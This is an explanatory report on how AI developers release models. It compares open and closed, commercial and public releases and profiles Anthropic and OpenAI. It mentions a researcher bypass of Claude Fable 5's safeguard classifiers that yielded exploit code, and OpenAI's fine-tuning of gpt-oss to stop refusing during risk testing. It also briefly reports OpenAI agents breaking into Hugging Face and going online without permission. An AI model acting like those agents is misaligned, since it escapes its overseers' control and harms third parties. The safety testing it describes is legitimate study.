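# Open or closed, commercial or public: how AI developers release their models

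## What "open", "closed", "commercial" and "public" mean for an AI model

AI models are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. Companies build most of the well-known ones, and governments, universities and nonprofit institutes build others. A model is open if its developer publishes it as a file that anyone can download. It is closed if the developer keeps the file on its own computers and either offers access through an app or a paid service or doesn't let outsiders use the model at all. Whether a model is open or closed is separate from whether its developer answers to investors who expect a return or to a government, a university or a charity's board.

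Both companies and public bodies can develop open or closed models. Most of the strongest open models come from well-funded companies, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. In late January 2026, people were downloading one of Meta's Llama models about 6 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They were downloading Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, 900,000 times a month, and a model in the OLMo family, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, 170,000 times. Some public bodies, meanwhile, train models that never leave their own computers.

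### The file and what people can do with it

A model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of a calculation, and weights, the numbers in the calculation that training adjusts until the answers become useful. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports that the number of weights can be as low as a few million in a small model and is 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025.

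Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The resulting weights are a file that is easy to copy. Anyone who has the file can run the model, study it, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users but does not affect copies on other people's machines.

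Having the file isn't enough to have a useful assistant. Producing each answer, a step engineers call inference, takes computing power, and a large model needs many specialised chips to answer many people at once. Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert" for this reason. So people who want to use a large open model often pay a hosting provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers. They usually reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to a model on someone else's machine. Closed models have APIs too, and the two can look identical to the customer. But any number of hosts can offer the same open model if its licence allows, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who offers it and at what price.

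Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, for instance to improve it at legal drafting or a minority language. People who have the weights can fine-tune the model as they like. Some developers of closed models sell a version of this through their API. The customer sends the examples, and the developer trains the model on its own computers and keeps the weights.

Distillation trains one model, the "student", to reproduce the outputs of another, the "teacher". The student's developer does not need the teacher's original training data. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, which are much cheaper to run. A competitor can attempt something similar with answers bought through an API, so keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent others from copying its abilities. Contracts offer some protection. OpenAI's terms,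 for example, forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, a restriction that Tan and colleagues count among the obstacles to independent research.

### Seven levels of release

AI models range from those outsiders cannot access to those with everything published, with several arrangements in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places these arrangements on a gradient and traces how developers moved along it. Openness was the norm until 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. After 2021, developers built many more systems and kept many more of them closed. Large companies led that shift, while smaller organisations founded to be open released most of the systems at the open end.

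Bengio and colleagues use a seven-level scale. The examples below are theirs, except OLMo in the last row, which Sieker and colleagues describe as fully open source.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
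| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it anywhere | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also download the training data and code, within limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Use, change and share all of it freely | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

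In this report, a model is open if anyone may download its weights, whatever the licence says about using them. A model that outsiders can fine-tune only through an API is therefore closed. According to Bengio and colleagues, common usage draws the same line.

The line is drawn there because a developer can reverse anything on the closed side. It can raise the price of an API, withdraw it, or fix a fault for all users at once. Alibaba removed the free version of its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026 without giving users a say, but people who had downloaded the weights of its Qwen models did not lose them. After an open release, the developer can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone switch.

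A single scale from open to closed is still crude. Paris and colleagues counted 98 distinct concepts of openness across different fields, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, object to any single scale, even one with seven levels. A developer can open some components of an AI system, such as its weights, code or data, and keep others closed, so they sort systems by component in a matrix. A matrix probably describes a model better. But who can run a model without the developer's consent, and who can alter it, depend more on the weights than on any other component, and those two questions matter most for competition and outside research.

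### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more narrowly. Under its Open Source AI Definition, the terms of release must let anyone use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system (including the code that filtered the data), and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

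Most downloadable models come with the weights and little else. Tan and colleagues contrast this with traditional open-source software, where the source code is a complete blueprint. Weights are only the end product, so people can run and fine-tune them but cannot check how the developer made the model.

The definition's clause on data is contested because it does not require developers to release all their training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share the data they lawfully can. For data that is publicly viewable or for sale, they must say how to get it. For data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records, they must describe it closely enough for, say, a hospital to assemble an equivalent set from its own patients. Some critics want all the data released, because otherwise outsiders cannot fully reproduce a model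 or check its security. The Initiative answers that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since copyright and privacy law often allow training on data but forbid redistributing it.

That seems a fair reason for the exception, but the exception can limit research, as one of the Initiative's own examples shows. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes a study in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved at different points in training. The same study would have been impossible, or at least much harder, with a model that met the definition by describing its data.

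While the Initiative was drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Mixtral from the French company Mistral, Grok from Elon Musk's X and Phi-2 from Microsoft failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. The Initiative treats these results as part of its drafting process and does not certify models. Still, T5 shows that a model from one of the largest companies in the world can be open source in the strict sense.

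The label also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk, on the reasoning that openness already brings transparency, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains. Some evidence supports this reasoning. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, developers with open weights scored higher on average, especially for disclosing how they built their models. This is a correlation, and many developers publish weights while disclosing little about the data. Critics call it "open-washing" when a company claims the credit of open source for a release that falls well short of it.

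### Three meanings of "public"

Writers on AI use the word "public" in at least three senses. Bengio and colleagues call weights "publicly available" when anyone can have them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, calls Google a "public for-profit company", meaning that its shares trade on a stock exchange. Sieker and colleagues use "public" for AI that serves the public and that the public has some control over. Meta's Llama 4 is public in the first sense and Meta is public in the second, but no public body owns or controls the model. From here on, "public" refers only to ownership and control.

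Two more uses of "public" can mislead. A "public benefit corporation" is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can shut others out. Weights on a download site come close to being a public good, but the chips that run them do not. Tan and colleagues compare this to a library that lends its books freely but has grown so large that visitors must hire a guide to find anything.

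Sieker and colleagues offer three tests of how public an AI project is.

- Public attributes concern access: whether people can get at the thing, because it is open, widely accessible or compatible with other systems.
- Public functions concern purpose. The project should serve a public goal, and often it fills a gap that the market has left. Spain's language model Alia, for instance, covers Spanish and four of the country's other official languages.
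- Public control concerns who decides. The public, through its institutions, governs the project, pays for it or produces it.

In their view, access and purpose are not enough to make a model public, because people can use an open model for entirely private ends and a private, closed system can serve a public goal. Public control is the minimum condition, though oversight or funding may be enough without state ownership. They place projects on a six-level gradient modelled on Solaiman's. Alia is at the top, because a public research centre in Barcelona trained it on its own supercomputer. OLMo is one level down, because the Allen Institute trained it on Google's machines and offers it through Google's cloud. Llama and the models of Mistral and DeepSeek do well on access but much less well on the other criteria.

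The test of access covers the same ground as the open-or-closed question. A model that a ministry trains, owns and keeps to itself fails this test, so Sieker and colleagues would not fully count it as public AI, even though the public owns it. Tarkowski and Sieker, in *European Public AI Policy Brief*, keep access in the definition, which makes sense for people who want to advise governments on what to build. It is less helpful for anyone who wants to know the separate effects of ownership and openness, because it combines the two in one score. Separating them means judging ownership only by the test of control, and openness by whether the weights are available.

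### Where nonprofits go

If owners are either commercial or public, nonprofits count as public. Tan and colleagues also include nonprofits in their list of institutions accountable to the public, alongside governments, national laboratories, public utilities and universities. The main argument for this grouping is that a nonprofit has no shareholders expecting a return, so it can give a model away without having to explain how it will recover the cost.

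Grouping nonprofits with governments as "public" hides important differences. Voters can remove a government but not the leaders of the Allen Institute for AI, whose board and donors decide what it does. A nonprofit may also depend on a company for computing power, as the Allen Institute has on Google.

OpenAI is the hardest case to classify. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, which is a public benefit corporation. After a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held shares worth roughly $130 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). OpenAI counts as commercial here because the company that builds and sells its models is for-profit, and its founders added a for-profit arm to raise money. Counting every nonprofit-controlled developer as public would include one of the world's largest sellers of AI.

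Some projects have no obvious owner. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI governance consider the market and the state but overlook a third arrangement, in which the people who produce and use a shared resource make its rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented such arrangements among fishers and irrigation farmers. One AI example is BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM model. The company Hugging Face led the project, which trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BigScience is probably closer to public than commercial, since public money paid for the computing, but neither category fits it well.

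### The grid

Crossing the two questions gives four cells.

| | Commercial | Public or nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Claude, from the American company Anthropic | Foresight, which researchers trained on the records of patients in England, inside the health service's secure computing environment |
| **Open weights** | Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | Apertus, from public institutions in Switzerland |

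The grid leaves out most of the detail above. It puts a model that no outsider has used in the same row as one that millions of people use through an API. It also puts OLMo, which was released with all its data, in the same row as models whose developers disclose almost nothing about their data.

The table sorts releases rather than developers, because one developer can have models in several cells. OpenAI, for example, sells access to GPT-5 through an API, and in August 2025 it also published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It therefore has models in both commercial cells. If a company stops publishing weights, its next model goes in the closed row, but its earlier models stay open.

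## Anthropic: closed models from a commercial company

Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude family of AI models and has not released the weights of any of them. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, started the company in 2021 and still lead it. In November 2026 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company says it keeps its strongest models closed because they are dangerous. It also makes nearly all its money by selling access to them, so its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

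### Who gets which model

The public uses Claude through a website, a coding tool and other apps. Subscribers get a weekly allowance and may have to buy credits for the newest model. Businesses and programmers use an API, either Anthropic's own or one that Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs in its cloud. They pay by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a much narrower kind of access. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic limited access to eleven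 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything as good. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received.

Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

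On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards so that Anthropic could sell a model this strong to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few Glasswing partners. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation for signs of dangerous work such as building a cyberattack. When one triggers, the user is notified and an older, weaker Claude model handles the request instead of Fable. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

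As of November 2026, the same arrangement is in place. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, and Mythos 5.2, the same model, goes only to security teams and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted. Security teams apply through a programme that has had three levels of access since October. Mythos now costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, about a third of the April price. On most work, Fable performs nearly as well as Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

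A developer can sell one model at two levels of safety only if it runs the model itself, because anyone who downloaded the weights could leave out the classifiers.

### What the developer can do while it holds the weights

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a July 2026 company statement that open weights are hard to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. The argument has four parts, and each depends on every request passing through computers that the developer or its cloud partners control.

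The developer of a closed model can monitor its use. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, because some misuse shows up only as a pattern across many requests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a case from the company's stock-market filing. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A few of the break-ins succeeded, so monitoring didn't prevent the harm, but it did reveal who was doing what. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, the model's developer would not have seen the activity.

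If the developer spots misuse, it can close the account. This works only as well as its checks on customers' identities, since a banned user may come back under another name. According to the filing, these checks vary between Anthropic's sales channels, people may get around its safeguards, and staff may disable them by accident.

The developer can also fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic had to do both within about three weeks of launching Fable 5.

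### The June 2026 order

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order under export control law, which the government normally uses to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology.

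The Commerce Department's order barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding. The company said that the government had given only verbal evidence, and that recalling products over one narrow bypass would stop all new releases if the same standard applied across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. Its stronger argument came from later tests, in which weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5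 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in the results, but if they are right, the order did little to keep these capabilities from anyone, since Kimi belongs to a family of models that people can download.

Some technologists blamed Anthropic for its own trouble. A Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in what AI companies and their chief executives had published that year. Anthropic used 5 such words per 1,000 and OpenAI used 0.6. The count shows that Anthropic warned more often, but not that the warnings influenced officials.

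The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to all customers the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

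These weeks are good evidence that a company can withdraw and repair a closed model. Anthropic removed a model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening and brought it back with a fix that nobody could decline. The government can also force a withdrawal, and it needed only one letter to one company to cut off users all over the world, none of whom had a say. It could order an American hosting provider to stop serving an open model too, but the copies on other people's machines would go on working. A foreign business choosing between a closed American model and an open one now has to count the possibility of being cut off as a risk. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish the nationality of users.

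A more basic limit on the safety argument is that keeping a model closed holds back its abilities only until someone publishes another model that has them. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic says it expects such abilities to spread before long. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones on average. If so, Glasswing gave defenders a few extra months, which are much more useful if they patch quickly.

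### Safety or revenue

Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its weights closed. It pays to train a model before it can sell access, and it recovers that cost by charging for use. If it published the weights, any hosting provider could offer Claude for little more than the cost of running it. Google and Meta could absorb the lost revenue because they also earn money from advertising, but nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools.

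The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Open models are taking a growing share of use. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, they handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, partly because keeping its weights closed lets it charge much more than providers of open models.

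Safety and commercial interest would both lead Anthropic to keep its best model closed, so that decision doesn't help distinguish the two motives. Its handling of harmless models is better evidence. In his July statement, Amodei described open weights without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Yet Anthropic has not published the weights of its old, weak Claude models, although anyone can download stronger models from other companies. Safety doesn't explain this well, but rivals would learn from the weights how Anthropic builds its models, and free copies could undercut its cheaper products. Lost sales of the old models are not the main reason, since more than 80% of last quarter's revenue came from models under six months old.

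Decisions that cost Anthropic money are evidence for the opposite view. It could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone in April but chose not to. The company acknowledged in June that its 30-day retention rule puts off customers who want no record kept, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention among the reasons for its slower third quarter. A sceptic can answer that calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI also publicised safety worries while withholding the model. But advertising would not require the restrictions to last, and they were still in place in November, seven months after the launch.

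The choice of partners is consistent with both commercial and safety motives. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the eleven launch partners, and by November all five had invested in Anthropic. They also make software and hardware that much of the world depends on, so a list chosen purely for safety would probably include most of them. It would be easier to tell the motives apart if we knew how many applicants Anthropic turns down, and whether it turns down its competitors' customers more often.

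In September, before its stock-market listing, Anthropic released updated models whose safeguards, by its own figures, step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions in each session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) presents the changes as a response to customers' complaints. The company may have built more accurate classifiers, or accepted more risk to please buyers. Measuring the share of harmful requests that get through, in the same way before and after the changes, would show which.

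Based on what is public so far, safety seems to be the reason Mythos has stayed restricted, and revenue the reason Anthropic publishes no weights at all.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has an unusual legal structure, meant to keep the company from deciding such questions on the basis of revenue. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, gives its mission as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must weigh that mission against shareholders' financial interests, and they have wide discretion in doing so. The prospectus warns investors that directors might give up profit for safety, which they are allowed to do, but it doesn't specify how much.

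The Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company and to bring expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to start by electing one of five directors and reach three as time passed or fundraising grew. The trust doesn't run the company and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

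The founders jointly own a company whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Neither this share nor the trust's entitles its holder to profits. Investors who bought in November have one vote per share.

Earlier in the year, the worry was investors' power over Anthropic. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported on a Harvard Law paper that made that case in June. The founders' share answers much of this worry, since outside investors cannot win an ordinary vote without them, but it raises the same question about the founders' own power. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that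 the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. The trust also looks to him like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so they have less reason than most owners to pursue profit. But the pledge gives the public no say in which models the company releases. No voter, government or public institution chooses the trustees or the founders. Private investors supply the capital and own the returns. Judged by public control, Anthropic is therefore commercial, as is OpenAI despite the foundation above it.

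The structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want looser safeguards or faster releases, but not from creditors and suppliers. Of the computing bills Anthropic has agreed to pay, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, and the trust's directors have to find that money just as any other directors would.

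## OpenAI: from an open nonprofit to a mostly closed company

OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders left in 2020, began as a nonprofit that planned to share its research, in the opposite corner of the grid from Anthropic. By December 2026 it was a business under a foundation, kept its best models closed, and was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Its ownership and release policy changed at different times, which makes it possible to ask how far one explains the other.

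### The promise of 2015

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its donors, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

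The announcement promised less than people often remember. It encouraged researchers to publish but did not oblige them to, and it did not mention model weights. The founders also left room for caution. In the copy that Conn (2015) reprinted that day in *OpenAI Announced*, they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website now says only "as possible".

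OpenAI later described its mission differently, on a web page published while it was still a nonprofit with 60 researchers and engineers. The mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. This goal does not require OpenAI to give any model away, because a developer can claim to spread benefits by selling cheap access.

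At first, OpenAI gave its models away. It published the code and weights of GPT-1, its first large language model (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The model came in four sizes, and OpenAI published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It held back the others because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with automated posts. It also withheld the training data, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out. OpenAI released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

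The delay was meant to allow time for research, which OpenAI's staff and outside partners carried out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real New York Times article. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real articles. A second study, which did not hand-pick the stories, found a smaller difference in credibility between the two largest models than between the two middle ones. By that measure, the last stage of the release added less risk than the one before it.

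Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. But a simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76% on text from a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, so a determined user could probably evade detection.

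OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing the idea, apparently because of the press coverage, but few concrete plans and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method would miss governments and skilled criminals. It also can't show whether the delay prevented any misuse, since nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February.

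Meanwhile, a student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish the model after talking to other researchers, but students at Brown University published a similar one. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because it had described the method and motivated people could repeat it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in 2026 also cannot stop others from building a similar model.

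Staged release also depends on the developer keeping the model's weights secure until the last stage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that when Stability AI tried a version of this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the company began offering hosted access.

For GPT-2, OpenAI itself chose four research partners and gave them early access under a legal agreement. A partner may worry about losing access if it publishes something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, which would remove that worry.

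### Investors and an API

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the main backer. It has invested $13 billion since 2019, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*.

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3 to customers through an API and did not publish its weights. The company said at the time that sales would help pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. It also kept its later flagship models closed, including those behind ChatGPT.

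Ilya Sutskever, the research director named in the 2015 announcement, came to defend this secrecy on principle. Björkegren quotes him predicting that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as unwise. Björkegren also reports the less flattering view that secrecy arrived at the same time as models that could make money, and that it lets their creators keep more of the value. The first reason OpenAI gave for the API supports that view, though it doesn't show that the safety reason was insincere.

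### The foundation's stake and powers

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped arrangement with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The foundation has much more control over OpenAI Group than its stake alone would give it. It appoints every director and can remove any of them. Its safety and security committee can order the company to halt the release of a model, under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorney general of Delaware. On paper, these powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, which elects four of that company's seven directors.

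In practice the check may be weaker. When the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards. The foundation also gains when OpenAI's shares rise, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in that company. In November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days.

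Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI at its founding, sued over its shift toward profit. The claim failed in 2026 because he had brought it too late, and his lawyer planned to appeal (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). The outcome therefore does not settle whether the founders broke a promise.

### The planned stock-market listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which lets the regulator read its prospectus before the public can. It said it might wait to list because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). In September, Altman ruled out listing in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be an ill-advised time "given everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

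He had reasons to worry about safety. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. In late September the company partly suspended training of its most advanced tools after another agent went online without permission, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Keeping weights closed does not prevent such accidents, because they happen on the developer's own computers.

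Money could also explain the delay. OpenAI is having trouble raising up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after hoping in September for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) gives these figures from the Financial Times, along with an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. That loss is more than thirteen times the founders' entire pledge. The company is now aiming for the first half of 2027.

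Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has told staff to prepare for the scrutiny that comes with public shareholders. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions* quotes his memo, in which he calls revenue "our most important business metric" and accepts that paying customers will sometimes get a new capability first. He adds that the money helps make those capabilities cheaper later, and that staff should resist pressures that get in the way of the mission. Brockman is also one of the two people credited with writing the 2015 announcement.

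### Why OpenAI published weights again

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which could compete with OpenAI's paid reasoning models. Days later Altman wrote in a public question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source wasn't the company's top priority. By the end of March OpenAI had promised an open-weight model.

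OpenAI had at least two competitive motives for releasing open models, besides a change of heart. Businesses and governments that wanted to run a model on their own machines could not buy one from OpenAI, and DeepSeek now offered them one for free. OpenAI also argued that the world should build on American open models.

The result was gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the larger runs on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Both come with a usage policy and the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The card describes the training data only in outline, so gpt-oss is open-weight but not open source in the strict sense.

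OpenAI kept its stronger models closed. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, compared with 85.2% for the closed o4-mini and 88.8% for the closed o3. On health questions, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3. Two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was also closed.

### Testing the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff tried to find out how dangerous it could become if misused. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal rates are the wrong measure, because an attacker who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

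They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods on the larger model. First they trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further in biology and hacking, with access to tools such as a web browser. They did not release the altered models.

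A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, so it used a version of o3 that rarely refused requests as the closed model for comparison. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and Qwen3 Thinking from Alibaba.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
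|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting experts' own unpublished procedures | Lower | Higher than all three |
| Four tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
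| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |

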